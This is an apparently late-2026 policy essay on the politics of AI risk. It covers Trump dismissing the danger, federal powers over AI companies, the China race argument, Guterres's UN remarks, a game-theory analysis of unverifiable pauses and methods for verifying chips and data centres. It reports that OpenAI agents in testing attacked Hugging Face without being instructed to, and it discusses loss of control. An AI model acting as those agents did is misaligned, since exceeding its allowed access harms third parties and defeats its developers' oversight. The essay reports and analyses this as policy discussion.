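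Huang's position is closer to Amodei's than it sounded in the phone call. Both men think a company that cannot control its models should slow down, but they disagree about whether companies can be left to decide that themselves. Huang's test depends on a company knowing it has a problem, and in July OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing.

Huang had also hinted at a commercial motive a few days earlier. Speaking about alarm over AI and cybersecurity, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that there was no better way to create demand "than to create a problem". Such alarm can benefit firms that sell security. But Nvidia would lose sales if AI companies bought fewer chips, so Huang has a commercial interest in playing it down.

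David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI and co-hosts the All-In podcast, has gone further. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he attributes AI alarmism to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he and his co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming elections and to open-source AI's threat to the leading companies.

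The leading companies have a motive to restrain open-source rivals, and donors fund organisations that work on AI risk, but neither fact shows coordination. A publicity campaign for OpenAI would also be unlikely to start with the attack on Hugging Face.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists associated with Princeton University, make a more substantial argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades, because organisations had to rebuild their work around them. They expect AI to spread slowly for the same reason, and most slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

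Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the fear that people will lose control of AI. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that a very capable system is dangerous only if people or events give it power. People usually test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions should fail while the stakes are still low. They also think too much of the debate concerns alignment, since engineers have other ways to control machines they don't fully trust, including monitoring, limited access, fail-safes and ordinary computer security. They would rather build society's resilience to many possible failures than restrict who may develop AI, because restrictions concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave fewer people to notice when something goes wrong.

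A sceptic can read the July attack as support for this view. OpenAI had left off safeguards that it already used elsewhere, a familiar security failure with a known remedy, and Hugging Face's own staff caught the agents.

The argument is weaker for AI companies than for hospitals or banks. A hospital can wait until a model has been shown to work, but AI developers use their own models first and give them broad access early. If recursive self-improvement happens, it will happen inside these few companies, and slow adoption elsewhere will not restrain it. A sceptic can reply that parts of AI research are also slow, such as experiments that need scarce computing power. The UN panel and Amodei had already differed over how far AI was speeding up its own development.

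The speed at which AI can improve itself therefore matters more to this disagreement than whether what happened in July was alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that a catastrophe is likely and to distrust any precise figure, such as Hubinger's. But Trump could justifiably call the danger a hoax only if he knew it was close to zero, and their essay does not establish that.

### The powers the government already had

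Trump had a stronger case when he said the government could already act against AI companies, though he had signed a document denying the most important power it was using.

That document is Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's order on AI, but he did not issue a full order of his own for more than 16 months. He did so in response to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had impressed the UN panel.

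*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The text also states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

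Trump had come close to signing a broader, stronger order. He called off the signing on 21 May because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the signed order provided the basis for a workable system but criticised Trump for leaving it optional.

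Within ten days the administration showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. On 12 June it used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the only way to comply was to switch both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company began restoring access the next day, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. Trump was presumably referring to the ban when he said he had already stopped Amodei.

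OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was acting at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. Adam Conner sets out this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does, because a company that has watched Anthropic lose two models will find it hard to refuse a request.

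The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but people elsewhere on the political spectrum reached the same conclusion. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, the author had predicted a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed the order, and by 26 June considered this correct. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

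Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments.

Critics also disagreed about why the administration had acted against Anthropic. The company had been fighting the Pentagon since February over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon was trying to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the ban had more to do with that dispute than with any real fear of the models. Conner allowed that the action may have been legitimate. Because the framework is secret, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the ban was a security decision or a reprisal.

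The government has real power over AI companies, but that power mostly does not reach the danger that Amodei and Coxon described. The June order covers who gets a finished model and when. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's testing programme, where no release decision applied. Some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same series that the administration had just cleared for broad release. The government's test also measures how well a model can hack, and a model that does well on it could be safe in the hands of careful users or could break its instructions.

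Criminal law has a similar gap. In his order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. It suits cases where a criminal sends an AI agent to steal data, but is much less suited to a company whose agent does so without being told to. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it.

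The government has even less power over open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back. The order to Anthropic worked because Anthropic still controlled both models. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

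### A president as the only guardrail

Trump's remark about a strong and smart president was partly a boast, but it also suggests an argument for presidential discretion. A president can act quickly. The Commerce Department restricted two models within days of the June order, while Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Discretion may suit a fast-moving technology because a detailed statute could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

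But discretion without published rules can serve other purposes. Conner imagined the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. He also pointed out that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested. No one has reported either happening, but the public would not necessarily find out if it did.

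Trump also has his own reasons to want AI to move fast. Data centre construction has accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term. Basu thought Trump saw the AI boom as his own achievement and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Trump's allies suspect AI companies of proposing rules that suit their interests, and the same suspicion should apply to Trump's proposal to rely on him alone instead of rules.

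Presidential action also has practical limits. Hugging Face, not a president, stopped the attack in July by cutting off the agents' access. A later president can revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

There were guardrails other than the president. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that New York and California had been passing laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Washington would create a national framework while temporarily overriding some state laws. The administration was already opposing state regulation. Its Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, though that law concerns a different harm from loss of control.

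### Whether slowing down would help China

Trump suggested, without giving evidence, that China might be behind the warnings. He also suggested that China would benefit if American companies slowed down, an argument that deserves a serious answer. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reported that he insisted the United States must keep its lead.

The argument is that American companies are ahead, and that if they slow down while Chinese companies do not, the gap will close. China may then become the first to have AI systems that matter for war, espionage and economic growth. A government that cares less about the dangers would be leading AI development, so the slowdown would have made the world less safe, and the United States would have lost its advantage.

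The evidence supports the first step. Conner, a critic of the administration, wrote in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a "clear lead", though Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were also developing frontier models. The best Chinese models were some months behind, and Amodei had spoken of spending an extra year or two on alignment. If only American companies stopped improving their models for that long, their Chinese rivals would very probably catch up.

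Amodei had not proposed that. His plan relied on international agreements, and Anthropic also wanted limits on chip sales to China. Altman, too, said the companies needed Washington's help with "international coordination". Trump's argument is therefore strong against a long slowdown by American companies alone, but weaker if China joins the slowdown or lacks the chips to exploit it. Whether China would join and whether anyone could check its compliance are separate problems.

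Trump's boast that America is leading "by a lot" also weakens his conclusion, because a larger lead gives the United States more time to work on safety before China catches up. If the lead were small, his fear would be more reasonable, but his boast would be less accurate.

Trump's own administration had already done some of what he warned about. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, judged that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in developing and selling rival models abroad. For 18 days, foreign customers could not use Anthropic's best models. The administration evidently accepted, in principle, that some security risks justified giving China an opening.

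Being first is an advantage only if the winner can control what it has built. If loss of control is impossible, as Trump claimed, racing adds little danger and the case for it is strong. But if loss of control is possible, an American company that wins could cause the same disaster as a Chinese one. The argument about China therefore depends on that danger being small, or at least smaller than the danger of coming second, and cannot show that it is unreal.

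### Why companies would ask for rules

Trump asked about bankruptcy to show that something was wrong with the companies' story, since no sane business leader would ask for ruinous regulation. He may be right that no industry has ever done so, but nothing Amodei had proposed was obviously ruinous. Admitting a team of outside evaluators costs a frontier company little compared with what it spends on computing power. Anthropic had also just gone 18 days without its two best models, a much harsher restriction than any in the first step of Amodei's plan. Limits on the pace of development would cost more, but Amodei wanted them to apply to competitors as well.

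Companies have asked for regulation before, sometimes for selfish reasons. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, and its smaller rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. AI companies have also had reason to prefer written rules to unpredictable ones. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June, after the action against Anthropic, that some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation. Conner notes that Biden's 2023 order placed only two main kinds of requirement on AI and cloud companies, and he considers both small compared with Trump's programme.

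Trump worried that the rules would destroy the frontier AI companies, while Vice President JD Vance worried that the companies would gain from them. Vance told reporters on 14 September that it felt "a little bit weird" to have so many frontier companies begging for regulation, and likened it to a Trojan horse. The same rules can hardly do both to the same companies, and Vance's view fits what is known much better, since Palihapitiya and Karpf had already described ways in which Anthropic could benefit. His suspicion is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules and whom they bind, but it does not show whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

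Vance's tone was otherwise milder. He said Americans should not "be scared of anything", but also that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly while competing with China.

### Markets, voters and Congress

American technology shares slumped on 14 September over fears that companies would spend less on AI, and Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, fell 3.4%. Any reassurance from Trump's posts and his call to Huang was not enough to reverse the day's losses. One day's trading is better evidence of expected spending on chips than of the odds of catastrophe, because even a shareholder who thinks the warnings are nonsense has reason to sell if she expects governments or companies to act on them.

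The dispute also came less than two months before the midterm elections, in which AI had become a liability for Trump. Boak reported that many voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education. People may have all these concerns, which are about things they can already see in their own towns and schools, without believing that AI could escape human control. Trump blurred this difference by placing AI and data centres in a single conspiracy. Conner had separated the two issues in August, when he warned that rules for frontier models would not by themselves resolve public anger, which was increasingly directed at data centres.

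Rahm Emanuel, a Democratic former congressman and White House chief of staff, had said on the Saturday that Amodei's essay amounted to an admission that the country was driving a dark road "with the headlights off", and accused Trump of nodding off. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The industry did not back him either. Microsoft published a code of conduct the same Monday that was meant to keep humans in control of AI.

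Congress had begun work on the subject before Trump's posts. By August, several senators had written to the administration for information about the secret framework, and members had introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner called early attempts to address some of the problems. He wanted Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. That would give the power Trump boasted of a firmer legal basis and also limit it. On 14 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that a meeting between AI executives and the White House was being planned.

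## What Guterres said on 16 September

Guterres met reporters in New York on Wednesday 16 September, two days after Trump's posts and six days before world leaders were due to gather. He said the world had entered "an era of deep uncertainty". Among other things, he called for a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, said Israel's annexation of the West Bank "must stop", and asked the parties to the conflict in the Middle East to respect shipping rights in the Hormuz and Bab al-Mandab straits. But he spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), the UN's own news report, carried by Global Issues. His first speech to the General Assembly, in 2017, had included two sentences on AI.

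*UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, follows his opening remarks on AI most closely. *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, adds his answers to reporters' questions about a summit.

### The argument

Guterres raised AI while surveying threats around the world, but he began with its benefits. He said it could speed up sustainable development, improve learning, strengthen health systems and help countries withstand climate change. He had praised the technology in similar terms for years.

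Guterres then said that more and more of the people who build AI were warning that its development had outrun what anyone knew about its dangers. Some of them wanted a pause, he said, and many wanted guardrails. He added that governments must not ignore concerns raised "by those on the frontlines".

Guterres worded this carefully. He did not say that the builders were right, and a government could take their concerns seriously, investigate them and find them exaggerated. He also chose the part of their case with the strongest evidence. The UN scientific panel had reached a similar conclusion in July, and it was arguably a more credible source for this than the companies, whose motives Trump and others had attacked. Guterres mentioned the panel as a source of the best available evidence for global discussions, but he based the warning itself mainly on the builders' concerns.

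Guterres then said that protecting citizens, including from AI, is the first responsibility of any government, and he called national action "essential". He gave this job to national governments first, although American officials had spent a year accusing the UN of seeking centralised control over AI. Trump also thought the American government should be able to restrain AI companies, and claimed that it already could. He and Guterres disagreed about whether one government acting alone is enough.

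Guterres thought it was not, because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. The botnet Amodei feared would spread across countries, as open-weight models do. But this does not quite mean that every country must help manage the risk, because an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the danger at its source. The rest of the world is exposed to that danger but has little influence over it.

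Guterres seemed to recognise this. He said the countries with the greatest capacity at the frontier "should establish mechanisms of contact, of exchange of information and some common guardrails", Slodkowski reported. Otherwise, he warned, a race to the bottom could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster". Contact is the easiest of the three, because rival governments can set up a line without trusting each other, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline in 1963. Exchanging information is harder when it concerns a rival's best models or security failures, and common guardrails would require each side to accept limits.

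The United States and China were already close to meeting the easiest of these requests. Reuters had reported earlier that lower-level officials from the two countries planned to meet in mid-September to discuss the risks of AI, separately from Trump's meeting with Xi the following week. Because both governments already had some interest in doing what Guterres asked, the request was realistic, but it was modest given his warning of global disaster.

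He was blunter about voluntary pauses, which he said would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua. Competitors can carry on during an isolated pause, nobody can tell whether an unverifiable one is being observed, and an uneven one may restrict some developers much more than others. The UN's news service took "isolated" to mean limited to a few countries, though the word could equally describe a pause by one or two companies. Guterres added that if governments believe development should slow when the risks become too great, they need "more than good intentions".

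This gave little support to either side of the American argument. Trump thought the existing guardrails were enough, and the companies had so far offered mostly promises. OpenAI had voluntarily halted some of its training, but outsiders could not check how much difference that made.

Guterres also wanted governments to reach a shared understanding of when "increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards, or additional measures". In practice, they would need to agree in advance on how to measure a model's abilities, what level should trigger action, and what that action would be. He suggested none of these. His scientific panel could help with the measure, but governments would have to settle the trigger level and the action.

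### Three existential threats

In the most quoted part of his remarks, Guterres called "runaway artificial intelligence" an existential threat to the world, alongside climate change and worsening inequality, Xinhua reported. He argued that countries therefore needed to work together more than before.

People who study catastrophic risk usually use "existential" only for events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many warnings from AI companies use the word in this sense. Diplomats often use it more loosely, for a threat to the survival of a state or a way of life. Rising seas are an existential threat to a low-lying island nation even if the rest of humanity survives. In everyday political speech, the word may mean little more than "extremely serious".

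Inequality does not fit the strict sense of "existential". UN News (2026) reported that in January, when Guterres set out his priorities for the year, he complained that the richest 1% held 43% of the world's financial assets, which he called "morally indefensible". Such concentrated wealth can corrupt governments and feed conflict, but it is not obvious how it could end the human species. Guterres was more likely using "existential" broadly than getting one of his three examples wrong. In January 2025 he had given the General Assembly a similar list of four ills, which also included armed conflict. He described them as threats that would at best disrupt the UN's entire agenda and at worst endanger human existence, a range wide enough to cover all four.

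So the list does not show that Guterres expects AI to kill everyone, or even that he thinks it probable. He gave no odds.

"Runaway" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody can stop a machine, which is close to loss of control, or that something is moving too fast. Guterres had used it in the second sense in July, when he opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* quotes him as saying that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that companies and governments were deploying it faster than anyone could keep up, "including the people building it". By September, after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed, many listeners would have heard the first sense, and he may have meant both.

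His language had become stronger. At an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he said AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity this century and "could also become one of its greatest risks" (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). Two months later he described a threat the world already faced. He may have been milder in Shanghai partly out of politeness, since he was a guest at an event that celebrates the industry. But he also spoke there before OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the attack, and before Coxon and Amodei published their warnings.

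The kind of danger had also changed. At the Security Council's debate in September 2025, speakers warned that the misuse or weaponisation of AI could pose an existential threat, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. "Runaway" AI suggests a danger that remains even when nobody intends harm.

Guterres grouped the three threats because all of them cross borders and no country can deal with any of them alone. But Trump had compared fears about AI to climate change in order to dismiss both, and an American who already distrusted the UN on climate was unlikely to trust it more on AI after hearing the two listed together. The grouping also didn't show that the evidence for runaway AI is much weaker than the evidence for warming.

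### A summit, but not that week

A reporter asked whether the following week, with senior officials from all 193 member states in New York, would be the perfect time for a summit on AI. Guterres replied that there was no time to prepare one properly, but he thought "a serious international summit" made full sense "at the right moment". He said it was "absolutely essential to have everybody on board", meaning governments, companies, scientists and civil society, and he hoped this would be possible. He said the UN would keep exploring "practical ideas and approaches" in the days ahead.

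The refusal was reasonable. Officials normally spend months negotiating what leaders will agree to at a summit, and Amodei's essay was four days old. A hurried meeting could have produced a vague statement, or a public quarrel that made later talks harder.

Guterres offered no date, host or agenda for the summit, and he had only three and a half months left in office, so it would probably depend on his successor and on governments willing to organise it. He also left its purpose unclear. Governments had already held several international AI summits since Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the UN's own Global Dialogue brings together the same four groups. A new summit would presumably have to involve heads of government and aim at commitments, which the Dialogue cannot make.

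His wish for everybody to attend is also slightly at odds with his request that the leading AI countries talk among themselves. A small group can negotiate faster and share sensitive information more easily, while a large meeting gives a voice to countries that would suffer from an accident they didn't cause. The United States and China could first agree on basic guardrails, and a summit could then ask other countries to adopt them, but Guterres did not propose an order.

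### What he left unsaid

None of the agencies' accounts quotes Guterres naming Trump or answering his posts. He did not use the word "hoax", discuss the American government's powers or address the argument that a slowdown would help China. He came closest to replying when he said that concerns from the front lines deserve attention, which contradicts Trump's view of the warnings. He may have avoided mentioning Trump because the cooperation he wanted was impossible without him.

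Guterres did not name Amodei either. The Associated Press wrote that he "was referring to" Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, but that is the agency's interpretation, and it only partly fits what he said. Guterres spoke of people who wanted a pause and people who wanted guardrails. Amodei wanted pacing, which differs from both, though it could include guardrails. Guterres came closest to that idea when he spoke of slowing development if the risks became too great.

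Guterres reported that some people wanted a pause and explained why a voluntary one could fail. A reader could take his criticism as an argument for a pause that is binding, shared and open to inspection, but he did not endorse a pause of any kind.

The accounts also contain no proposal for a treaty on frontier AI or for a new agency. Guterres had gone further in 2023, when he suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 24 November 2026 he again went further than he had in September, calling for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

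### Headlines and first reactions

Reuters headlined Slodkowski's report "UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down", as did the Singapore broadcaster CNA, and the first sentence described Guterres as at odds with the president. Both statements are accurate, but "after" can suggest that Guterres was replying to Trump, and his words do not establish that. He was giving a press conference about the coming high-level week, and he had made much of the same argument in Geneva ten weeks before Trump's posts. The events of September probably explain why he spent so long on AI, but those events involved Coxon and Amodei as much as Trump.

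The Associated Press instead put the race to the bottom in its headline, while Xinhua led with the call for a global effort on guardrails and did not mention Trump. The Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社) also left Trump out of its headline, *联合国秘书长警告AI风险* (2026), but noted the disagreement in its opening paragraph.

Two Russian state outlets interpreted "runaway" as loss of control, with different degrees of certainty. Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) treated the threat as present. RIA Novosti wrote in the headline of *Генсек ООН предупредил, чем может обернуться потеря контроля над ИИ* (2026) that losing control of AI "may become" one. Sputnik was closer to Guterres on the timing, since he had said that the world faces these threats now, but "loss of control" is more specific than his ambiguous "runaway".

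Reports published that day carried no response to Guterres from the White House or any other government. Many governments were about to speak in New York themselves and had little reason to comment early. The same day, Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the industry's calls for a slowdown and said every AI company must make sure its own technology is safe. The following Tuesday, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

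## Why a pause that nobody can check may fail

Guterres had said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. People in the AI companies had been making a similar argument since June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic that month backed a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

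### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, lead the field, and each can either pace its work or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

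If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. This can happen even if neither is reckless and both sincerely prefer a world in which everyone paces. A promise to pace doesn't change the outcome, because each would gain by breaking it.

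Now suppose they sign an agreement to pace. A developer that races anyway has a chance *p* of getting caught and losing *c* as a penalty. On average, racing is now worth 4 − *pc* against a rival that paces and 2 − *pc* against one that races, while pacing is still worth 3 and 1. In both cases, pacing is as good as racing when *pc* is 1 and better when *pc* is higher. If the penalty is 2, the chance of getting caught must therefore be at least one half for pacing to be as good as racing.

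If B catches A in time and goes back to racing, A's score drops from 4 to 2, which is a penalty of 2 without anyone levying a fine. A penalty of 10 would deter cheating even if the chance of detection were only one in ten, but powerful states rarely let anyone impose penalties that large on them. No penalty is large enough to deter cheating on an unverifiable pause, because the chance of detection is zero.

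An agreement can fail even when inspectors catch some cheats, if they are more likely to catch one side than the other. Suppose the penalty is still 2, and inspectors have a 60% chance of catching A, whose staff and local press speak freely, but only a 20% chance of catching B. B would gain 1 by cheating and expect to lose only 0.4, so it races. A would expect to lose 1.2 by cheating, so it keeps its word and ends up with 1. A would have had 2 without an agreement, so it should refuse to sign.

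The pause is isolated if a third developer, C, stays outside the agreement and keeps racing. If C is close behind, A and B might get only 1 each by pacing, and 2 each by racing. Even perfect inspection of A and B could not save that agreement, because both would be better off without it. If C is two years behind, pacing might still be worth 2.5 each for a while. A pause among the leaders can hold without the others for roughly as long as the others stay behind, and for longer if the leaders control the chips the others need. But an accident elsewhere could still harm the leaders. The Toda Peace Institute made this objection to Amodei's idea of a coalition of democracies, arguing that a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members alike.

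This argument depends on the danger being real. Racing together scores 2 rather than 3 only because it makes a disaster more likely. If, as Trump holds, the danger is not real and racing does no harm, developers who race together score at least 3 each. Each still does best by racing, but neither ends up worse off than if both had paused, so there is no dilemma and money spent on inspectors would prevent nothing.

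The incentives would also change if the danger were greater than the table assumes. If a company racing alone would probably lose control of its own system, its payoff might fall from 4 to 2.5. Each developer would then prefer to pace as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and inspection would serve more to reassure developers than to deter them from racing.

### How long an agreement could last

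Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a more detailed version of this game in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The game has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If either catches the other cheating in time, both go back to racing. With Gan's scores, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. But at that rate, a follower that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time.

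Gan's main point is that a secret project moves faster the later it starts, because both countries keep adding chips during a pause. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that starts two years into the pause needs less than six. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for a voluntary agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

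Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, not from evidence, so negotiators cannot use them to predict how long a real pause would last. The example shows why an inspection system that is good enough when an agreement is signed may not stay good enough.

### Counting and locating chips

The petition's signatories conceded that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). Researchers had been working on some of the technical tools for several years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check both that the computing a developer declares follows the rules and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Most proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes many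 thousands of them and because chips, unlike algorithms, can't be sent electronically.

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits, and that three firms supply the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre.

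Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Tracing chips to an owner does not always show where they are.

One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, since it reveals little beyond a chip's identity and rough position. It estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a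 basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own.

The method does not work on chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it does not show what a chip is computing. A cheat could also fake a chip's location by using very fast private cables or taking over one of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald designed their proposals for American export controls, which let Washington attach conditions to a sale. China would have good reason to distrust a tracking system run by an American company, so an agreement between the two countries would need a design that both could examine.

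### Inspecting data centres and training runs

Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare serial numbers with the records and check that the machines work. Regulators already carry out such visits. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective but invasive, because outsiders see a company's equipment and how it has arranged it.

Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for the missing ones, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against such tricks by switching on a sample of machines and checking people's credentials in advance, but they can't visit a site they don't know about.

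Counting working chips does not show whether a company is using them to serve customers or to train a stronger model. To show that, developers would have to report their training runs, including the code, the data and the amount of computing used. A checker could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the results match, and compare the declared computing total with measured power use or traffic between chips. These checks would catch false reports but miss training on undeclared chips, and a developer might design code or data to pass a partial rerun.

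Training reports also contain some of the industry's most valuable secrets, including the models themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest running checks on small computing clusters that both sides have physically secured, which could keep the underlying material secret. Nobody has yet built such a system at the scale an agreement would need. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in August by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds these tools, so it has an incentive to be optimistic about them.

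Independent researchers have been hopeful too, with conditions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, from July 2025, judged that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around the technical methods until much more research was done. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. That would allow an earlier agreement, but states would have to show inspectors more of what they most want to hide.

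A slowdown in AI development would be harder to enforce than a full stop. To check a full stop, inspectors could in principle confirm that a data centre is only serving customers and not training any models. To enforce a slowdown, governments would first need a measurable definition of progress, and Baker and colleagues warn that a company can obey a technical rule that fails to make anyone safer.

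### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites are the main way to look for undeclared data centres. Analysts can recognise a large one by its cooling equipment, without the country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

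The 10-megawatt figure rests on one public analysis, in which a computer program found every site in its sample above that size. Of the smaller sites, it missed all four that it had not recognised. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in that analysis was trying to hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records can help, because a data centre draws a large, steady load. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. A government also needs the local power company's cooperation to see the records, which reveal how much electricity other businesses use. Neither satellites nor electricity records show what the chips are computing.

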